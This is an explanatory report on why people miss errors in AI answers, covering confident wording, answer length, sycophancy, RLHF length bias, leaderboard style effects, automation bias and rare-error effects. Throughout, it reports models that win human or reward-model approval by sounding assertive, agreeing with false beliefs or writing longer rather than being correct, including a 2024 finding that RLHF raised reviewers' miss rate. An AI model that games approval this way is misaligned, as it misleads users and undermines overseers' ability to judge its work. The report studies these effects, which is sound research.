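Formalizing a proof can also reveal errors that human reviewers missed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to about 15,000 pages, written by many mathematicians over several decades. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math reports that the formalization exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, and the theorem itself is true.

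The authors, any reviewers and the mathematicians who later used the papers had all missed these errors. Experts can thus believe a true theorem for good reasons while overlooking false steps in its proof, much as the readers in earlier sections accepted faulty explanations of correct answers.

The same method works for software. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes found bugs it had to fix before the proof could succeed. Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts so long. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

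Each proof covers only the property someone chose to state. For one library used with RISC-V processors, the proof shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. A user who hears that the library is "verified" may expect much more. A version of the "/safedir" function could satisfy a similar proof and still open "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", because reading a file from the wrong directory is not a memory error.

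## Do confident wording and length make wrong answers more convincing?

Confident wording seems to hide errors. In a 2023 experiment, crowd raters reported factual errors in about 2% of assertively worded answers, but a careful check of a sample found them in about 25%. Longer explanations make people more confident in both right and wrong answers, without helping them tell the two apart. People tend to prefer longer answers, but this doesn't necessarily mean they missed mistakes in them.

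### Assertive answers and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers added a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd raters marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked about 60 answers in each style themselves to estimate the true error rates.

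| Style of the answers | Factually wrong according to crowd raters | Factually wrong according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The raters reported three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many in the cautious answers. If the researchers' samples were typical, the raters missed at least 91% of the wrong answers in the assertive style, 79% with no style instruction, and 43% in the cautious style. These figures are minimums because they assume that every error the raters reported was real. Complex language made no clear difference to how many errors the raters reported.

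The miss rates are rough estimates. Those from the researchers' own ratings are based on only about 6 to 15 wrong answers per style, and the researchers acknowledge that these ratings were not strictly unbiased. The crowd miss rates combine several people's verdicts on each answer, so a rater may have noticed an error but been outvoted.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious style wrote that it knew little about the drink and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Nearly a quarter of them were refusals, which the table leaves out. The errors that remained in the cautious answers may have been easier to spot than those in the assertive ones.

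Raters were allowed to look facts up, and the instructions suggested Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair, which is little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

The effort of looking things up can't be the whole explanation, though. Raters also marked whether an answer misrepresented information in the request, such as a news article to be summarized, which they could check against the text in front of them. They still reported such errors in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

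All five models are long out of date, so these error rates don't describe current models. The effect of tone may have changed less, because it depends on the readers as well as the model.

### Convincing answers that confirm a false belief

An answer can also persuade users by agreeing with what they already believe. Researchers call this tendency in AI systems sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to a user stating each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other argued persuasively that the user was right.

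Five crowd raters compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correct reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. One of the harder misconceptions was that an inequality keeps its direction when you multiply both sides by a negative number, which is essentially the mistake in the false proof about x + 1/x.

The false replies in this test were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not select the correct replies this way, which gave the false ones an advantage when raters compared the two.

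Some of the labels are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claim that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", and Sharma and colleagues accept that some of the claims they labeled as misconceptions may be true. Part of the drop in reliability on harder items could come from raters who disagreed with the label for good reasons.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar choices. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the persuasive false reply to the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction was only a short remark such as "I don't think that's right", it preferred the false reply for 95% of all misconceptions. Because the short remark contains little detail, the 95% figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as a preference for agreement.

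Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this finding further with a reanalysis of three preference datasets. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

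### Does uncertain wording help?

Confident wording would be useful if an AI sounded sure only when it was likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 online participants in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia collections, and the researchers chose many on which the models were unsure. The AI answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

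The researchers measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones by the probability that they would rate a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw the AI's ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer, scored 75% to 78%, but participants could not see it. The models therefore had information about their likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

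In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each less certain phrase lowered participants' confidence in the answer. The researchers then selected the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, participants estimated the AI's accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than participants who had seen ordinary explanations.

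That last result is simulated, since nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. Such an assistant would still mislead people at times. A score of 75% means that in about a quarter of pairs, the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one. Saying "I am sure" in those cases would make the wrong answer more convincing.

Uncertain wording can also introduce errors. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together.

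Lower confidence is also different from lower reliance. On the exam questions, participants answered after seeing the AI's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on those questions. Most participants were not experts and had only the explanation to go on, so doubt alone did not lead them to better answers.

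### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the AI's explanations in the same experiment. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and how sure the AI was, in a sentence of about nine words. Participants were most confident in the answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

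The extra text did not help participants find the wrong answers. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are lower than those for ordinary explanations, probably because the experiment deliberately used both confident and uncertain wording for right and wrong answers.

In signal detection terms, longer explanations made people less willing to flag answers as wrong, without making them better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Reviewers who become more trusting in this way would miss more wrong answers but also wrongly flag fewer correct ones.

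### How much of an RLHF reward gain was length?

If people prefer long answers, RLHF can teach models to write them, because it trains models on people's preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens. Any increase in reward within a group could not come from length, so they compared the average of these increases with the total increase.

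| Preference data | Who or what supplied the preferences | Average length before and after training | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | An automatic procedure | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% |

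On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Length mattered less for the technical questions, where the answers were already near the maximum length before training.

Next, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, the formula gives a 156-token answer a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer a reward of 0.5. AI judges simulating human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model before this training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the conversation data, the formula did as well as the real reward model, at 64% compared with 63%.

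Length alone did not always make judges prefer an answer. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers from the model trained with the formula. The researchers suggest that a second part of the training, which penalizes large departures from the original model, kept the trained model from filling space with repetition and led it to write more descriptive answers.

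The reward models seem to have exaggerated a mild human preference for longer answers. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. But when the researchers balanced the WebGPT data to remove this tendency, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. None of these figures measures how often people missed errors, because the study did not check whether the answers were correct.

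### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides better evidence of what people themselves prefer. Users of the site ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site ranks models by these votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", a way to estimate how much of a model's ranking comes from the length and formatting of its answers.

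The usual ranking method is the one that reward models use. Each model has a strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B depends on β_A − β_B. Style control adds four terms for differences in style:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

x = (β_A − β_B) + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

Each style term starts as a relative difference. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02). LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the four coefficients comparable. It estimated the coefficients and the model strengths together from the votes, and found that length mattered far more than formatting.

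Suppose two equally strong models answer a question with the same formatting, but A uses 300 tokens and B uses 100. The relative difference in length is 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5. If rescaling turns this into 1, then x = 0.249 and A wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%, of such votes. The ordinary method would count these extra wins as strength and rate A about 43 points above B on the Elo scale, a chess rating system that the site also used.

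Adjusting for all four features changed the ranking of many models in 2024, but the first-place model stayed first. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Style control cannot show that the longer answers did not deserve to win. LMSYS notes that length and quality may go together, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. If people vote for longer answers because they are more complete, style control removes part of a real advantage. Users also vote without a reference label, so a 56% share of wins could come from readers who missed errors in the longer answer or correctly found it more useful.

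### Llama 4 and later rankings

The best-known dispute over such votes came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second but fell to fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

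The version of Maverick on LMArena also differed from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, changed its policies and added the released version. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

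The gap between 2nd and 32nd place shows how much customization can matter, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from style, because the two versions may also have differed in content. The votes also don't show whether voters overlooked more errors in the experimental version, because voters only chose which answer they liked better.

The organizers of such rankings now adjust for more than length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) added adjustments for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

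According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site (now called Arena) corrected for two more biases in May 2026. When it turned an ordinary chat into a contest between two models, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Since June, Arena has ranked AI agents separately, using signs of how users react to the work, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt.

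Like human voters, AI judges can be swayed by style and length. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models can favour longer answers that are no better than shorter ones, or even worse.

### Polished work and less checking

Style can also make a model seem more capable than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) examined models trained to imitate ChatGPT and found that raters mistook the imitation of ChatGPT's style for competence. Sharma and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that human evaluators are imperfect.

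In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd raters, experts and AI judges compare answers deliberately written to contain factual errors, be too short or have grammatical mistakes. Overall, they rated the answers with factual errors higher than the short or ungrammatical ones. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is short or badly written, but they have to know or look up the facts to spot a factual error.

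People's behaviour in real conversations fits this pattern, though other explanations are possible. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an app. Users gave more instructions in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

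But they did less visible checking. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished.

Users may also have checked the artifacts elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. And some artifacts, such as a web page design, contain few facts to check. The study recorded what people typed but not how polished the output was or whether it contained errors, so it can't separate these explanations.

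Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) suggests that checking outside the chat is common, at least among experienced users. An AI interviewer asked 129 people who had registered for Anthropic's courses how they checked Claude's output. About half described comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person's opinion. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a lack of expertise in the subject. They had chosen to learn about using AI, so they probably check more than most users do, and the findings rely on their own descriptions of their habits.

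### When people prefer the shorter answer

Evaluators sometimes prefer much shorter answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 real questions about drug treatment that a German hospital's advice service received in 2023, nearly all from physicians. It compared ChatGPT's answers, which had a median length of 186 words, with those of the service's physicians, which had a median of 77. Three evaluators, two junior doctors and a specialist in clinical pharmacology, preferred the service's answer in 97% to 100% of cases.

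Good writing didn't help the longer answers either. One of the junior doctors gave them the same median score for language as the physicians' answers, but preferred the physicians' answer to 68 of the 70 questions.

This evidence is limited. The evaluators were not supposed to know who had written each answer, but they correctly identified ChatGPT's in at least 69 of 70 cases, so they may have marked it down for being AI. ChatGPT was also running on GPT-3.5, and some of its errors were not subtle. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and an evaluator who noticed such a mistake would reject the answer regardless of its length.

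An earlier study by Ayers and colleagues, which Krichevsky and colleagues discuss, had the opposite result, although answer lengths were similar in the two studies. Its evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum above physicians' answers for both quality and empathy. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'. Length therefore can't explain why only one study's evaluators preferred the chatbot. The earlier study also differed in that its questions came from the public, not doctors, and its evaluators did not assess factual accuracy.

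Longer answers can also be better because they contain useful information. A patient may need an explanation that a pharmacologist doesn't. The radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning made more accurate diagnoses than those without AI. Hosking and colleagues found that raters scored longer answers higher only up to a point, after which the answers became repetitive and the scores fell.

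### Preferring a long answer and missing its error

A person can notice an error in a long answer and still prefer it because the rest is more useful. A person can also miss the error and choose the better answer for some other reason. The drug study contains an example of the second case. The specialist reported factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, but one of the junior doctors reported them in only 23. This doctor must have accepted at least 16 of the 39 answers that the specialist considered wrong, or 41%, while almost always preferring the physicians' answers. (The specialist may have been wrong about some of them, since the evaluators often disagreed about errors.)

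Factual errors also have a limited effect on people's preferences. In another part of Hosking and colleagues' study, one group of raters marked errors and a second group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score much more than making a factual error did. The second group might have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and cared less.

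If people notice errors but give them too little weight, asking them to judge accuracy separately should help. Wu and Aji tried this by having each answer rated on several qualities instead of one. Their method made AI judges better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd raters' evaluations, which suggests that the crowd raters were overlooking errors rather than giving them too little weight.

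There is more direct evidence that confident wording hides errors than that length does. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to mark errors in answers with different tones, and compared their marks with a careful check. On length, the votes in Chatbot Arena and the rewards in Singhal and colleagues' experiments show only preferences, and Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence rather than error detection. Participants in the Stack Overflow experiment blamed thorough, readable solutions for some of the errors they missed, but that is their own explanation.

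Length could also hide errors without making an answer more convincing. Suppose an answer contains one false claim and a reader has time to check three claims chosen at random. The reader has a 50% chance of checking the false claim if the answer makes six claims, but a 25% chance if it makes twelve, even if the reader trusts both answers equally. The same applies to long critiques, which can contain more spurious problems for a reader to rule out.

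Researchers could test whether longer answers hide errors by leaving readers less time to check each claim or by being more persuasive. They could plant the same error in a short and a long version of an answer and ask people to mark it, giving some readers the same time limit for either version and others unlimited time. If people missed the error more often in the long version only when time was limited, the extra text would be leaving them too little time to check. If they still missed it more often without a limit, the longer answer would probably be more convincing as well.

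## Why do people miss errors they have the knowledge to catch?

People tend to start from the answer they are given and correct it too little. In a 2026 experiment, teachers had everything they needed to fix a wrong grade, but on average they left about half to two-thirds of the error in place, even when they thought a colleague had made it. People may also miss more errors when errors are rare, and they have little reason to check when somebody else suffers the consequences of a mistake. Paying people for accuracy and telling them immediately when they were wrong has helped in experiments, but many still followed wrong advice.

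### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to the researcher Ben Green, quoted in *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024). People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The term "automation bias" describes people's behavior without explaining it. One explanation is trust, since people who have seen a system succeed may watch it less closely. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer seen. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the roll influenced their decision. In another experiment, estate agents relied on manipulated listing prices as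 heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely denied it.

Nobody thinks that dice know the right sentence. An AI's answer could therefore influence people who don't trust the AI at all.

### Do teachers correct an AI less than a colleague?

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct an error differently depending on who they think made it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's answer in their own subject, a suggested score of 5 out of 10, and a list marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect. The fair score was 8 in the "harsh" condition, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the "lenient" condition, where only one was. A randomly assigned label attributed the suggested score to a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured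 how far it was from the fair score.

| Suggested score | Average gap with "human" label | Average gap with "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline result, a 22% larger gap for AI-labelled scores, applies only to the harsh condition. In the lenient condition, the label made no significant difference. The 22% is the difference of 0.30, adjusted for teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, divided by 1.39. Without the adjustment, the averages in the table differ by about 14%.

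The suggested score may have mattered more than the label. A teacher who left the score at 5 would have had a gap of 3, and the average gaps were 1.4 to 1.9, so much of the error remained under either label. But every group saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from anchoring. Some teachers may have given marks for effort or thought some parts of the answer deserved more credit than others.

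Labelling a harsh score as the AI's rather than a colleague's reduced corrections most among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap.

Megalokonomou thinks teachers interpret strictness in an AI as competence, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, and they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both conditions. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant.

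*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026) found no significant difference in how well people detected inconsistencies in AI-written passages, whether they thought the author was human, thought it was an AI or had no information about it. The developers in Khojah and colleagues' study, however, spent longer on code labeled as AI-generated. Beliefs about the source seem to affect some tasks and not others, so they can explain only some missed errors.

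### Cognitive surrender

People can also skip their own reasoning and adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

Their participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and anyone who can add can check it.

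In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without ChatGPT got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They were more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

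Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions, and followed its wrong answers 80% of the time when they did. But many of them would have made the same mistake alone. Wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions. If they affected only the people who asked for them, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where people consulted the AI, which means that wrong advice kept people from a right answer roughly a quarter of the time.

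Time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. In a second experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with a 30-second limit and 75% without one. The limit did make people worse at solving the puzzles themselves.

Access to AI can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

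In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI but only 3% when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this increase with earlier evidence that searching the internet makes people overrate their own knowledge.

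Neither study tested experts, who may be better at noticing when an answer in their own field looks wrong. The participants were online volunteers and people recruited by a university laboratory, and most of those in the film experiments did not know the answers. The AI was also wrong far more often than people would expect a current model to be on ordinary questions.

### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

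As AI models improve, reviewers see fewer errors, which could make them more likely to miss those that remain. Psychologists know this pattern as the prevalence effect from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

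*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average effect.

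A small drop in false alarms can come with many more missed errors. Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. A second reviewer who is equally able to tell wrong answers from correct ones (the same *d′*) but wrongly flags only 3% of correct answers would miss about 64% of wrong ones.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss something than to notice it, most of a group will probably miss it too.

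Applying the prevalence effect to AI text is still only an analogy, because no published experiment appears to have varied how often AI-written answers contain errors and measured how many people missed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but the experiment didn't measure how many errors they missed.

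The effect could be weaker for text, because people who review AI answers seldom learn whether they were right. In visual search, the effect is larger when people get this feedback after every image, probably because most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect even reverses, and people flag more borderline cases as clear ones become rare.

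### When skipping a check is rational

A reviewer may be able to find an error but have no good reason to look for it. Leaving false alarms aside, a check is worthwhile if

share of answers that are wrong × share of those errors the check catches × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of an AI's answers are wrong and a careful check catches 60% of the errors. The check takes ten minutes of the reviewer's time, worth $10. A missed error costs $5,000 in total. The reviewer bears only $200 of that, for redoing the work, and a client and others bear the rest.

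| | For the reviewer | For everyone affected |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a missed error | $200 | $5,000 |
| Average loss that one check prevents | 0.02 × 0.6 × $200 = $2.40 | 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 |
| Cost of the check | $10 | $10 |
| Average result of checking | $7.60 loss | $50 gain |

The reviewer is better off approving every answer without reading it, although each skipped check leaves everyone collectively $50 worse off on average. More knowledge would change the reviewer's incentive only if it made the check faster or more reliable. A reviewer who bore at least $834 of the loss would have a reason to check.

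If a better model makes only a tenth as many errors, each check prevents an average loss of $6, so a $10 check is no longer worthwhile, even counting the benefit to everyone. It would still be worthwhile if a missed error cost $50,000. An expensive check can also cost more than it saves. In Niwa and colleagues' study, professional annotators charged about $85 to check all the facts in a typical answer, more than the $60 saved in the first example.

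Checking only suspicious answers can save reviewers money, but it misses subtle errors because they don't look suspicious. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had noticed false AI output named poor quality as the main sign. People who rely on that sign will approve polished answers without checking them.

How much checking an AI's work needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

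The effort required is a poor explanation by itself for the teachers' results, since they only had to count the correct parts on a list of five. However, they gained nothing by getting the grade right.

### Do warnings, training or incentives help?

General warnings have done little to help. In an experiment Requarth describes, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on issues such as the death penalty, even when the researchers had warned them. That experiment measured opinions, not missed errors, but a warning also had little effect on the clinicians in FindTheFlaws.

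People catch more errors when software highlights the likely ones. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, people who saw AI text without highlighting missed 31% more errors in one task and 10% more in another than people who saw likely errors highlighted. This kind of help depends on software that can identify likely errors.

Slower reading may make people more cautious without making them more discerning. When Flores Cruz showed passages at 100 words per minute instead of 600, readers noticed more of the inconsistencies, but they also became more likely to report one whether or not it was there. Their ability to tell consistent passages from inconsistent ones did not change.

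There is little direct evidence on whether training helps people catch errors. Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians does not provide any, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Knowing more about AI does not always help. In a study that Requarth cites, people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their answers to law school admission questions but worse at judging how well they had done.

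Practice with immediate feedback looks more promising. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), it made people better at recognizing AI writing and at judging their own accuracy, but the study didn't test whether they could find errors in the writing.

Feedback can also counteract the prevalence effect if people practise on enough real targets. On a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, Epping and colleagues mixed in images with known answers and told workers whether they had judged those correctly. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when only 20% were. An employer could similarly plant known errors in the AI answers that its staff review. Staff may then raise more false alarms, as participants did in an earlier visual-search experiment with bursts of frequent targets, described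 in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Incentives have produced some of the clearest gains, especially when combined with feedback. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants $0.20 for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

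Financial incentives without feedback had a smaller effect in the film experiments. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were at least 50% sure. In one experiment, these stakes raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27% for the same stakes. People with AI said "I don't know" to only 8% of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

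Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring, but there is little evidence on how well it works. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells and the physicians who diagnosed rare blood diseases gave their own answers first, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features meant to make people think before they accept AI output, but its 214 participants worked with a plan the AI had already written.

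An independent first judgment also takes a lot of work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A team could ask for one on a random sample of cases and compare it with the reviewer's final answer to see how often the AI's answer leads reviewers to abandon a correct judgment.

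## Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Training on human approval can make errors harder to spot, but researchers disagree about how much ordinary training has this effect. In a 2024 experiment, people missed 41% of a model's wrong answers about a text before the model went through RLHF and 65% afterwards. Other researchers later found that the model had rarely been given enough of the text to answer correctly, so sounding right was almost the only way it could score well. In 2026, a model trained on an AI judge's scores eventually became less accurate while those scores kept rising. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with human reviewers and a current model.

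### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities in RLHF:

- **True correctness** is whether an answer is actually right.
- **Human approval** is whether a person with limited time accepts the answer.
- **Reward** is the score an answer earns in training, usually from a reward model that predicts human approval.

Developers want correct answers, but establishing correctness is expensive, so they collect approval and train the model on the reward instead. Approval can rise without any gain in correctness:

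approval rate = *c* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*) × *m*

Here *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *f* is the false alarm rate and *m* is the miss rate. Suppose half the answers are correct, and reviewers reject 20% of the correct answers and miss the errors in 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 55%. Training could raise it to 65% by making 70% of the answers correct, or by raising the miss rate to 50% while half the answers are still wrong. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

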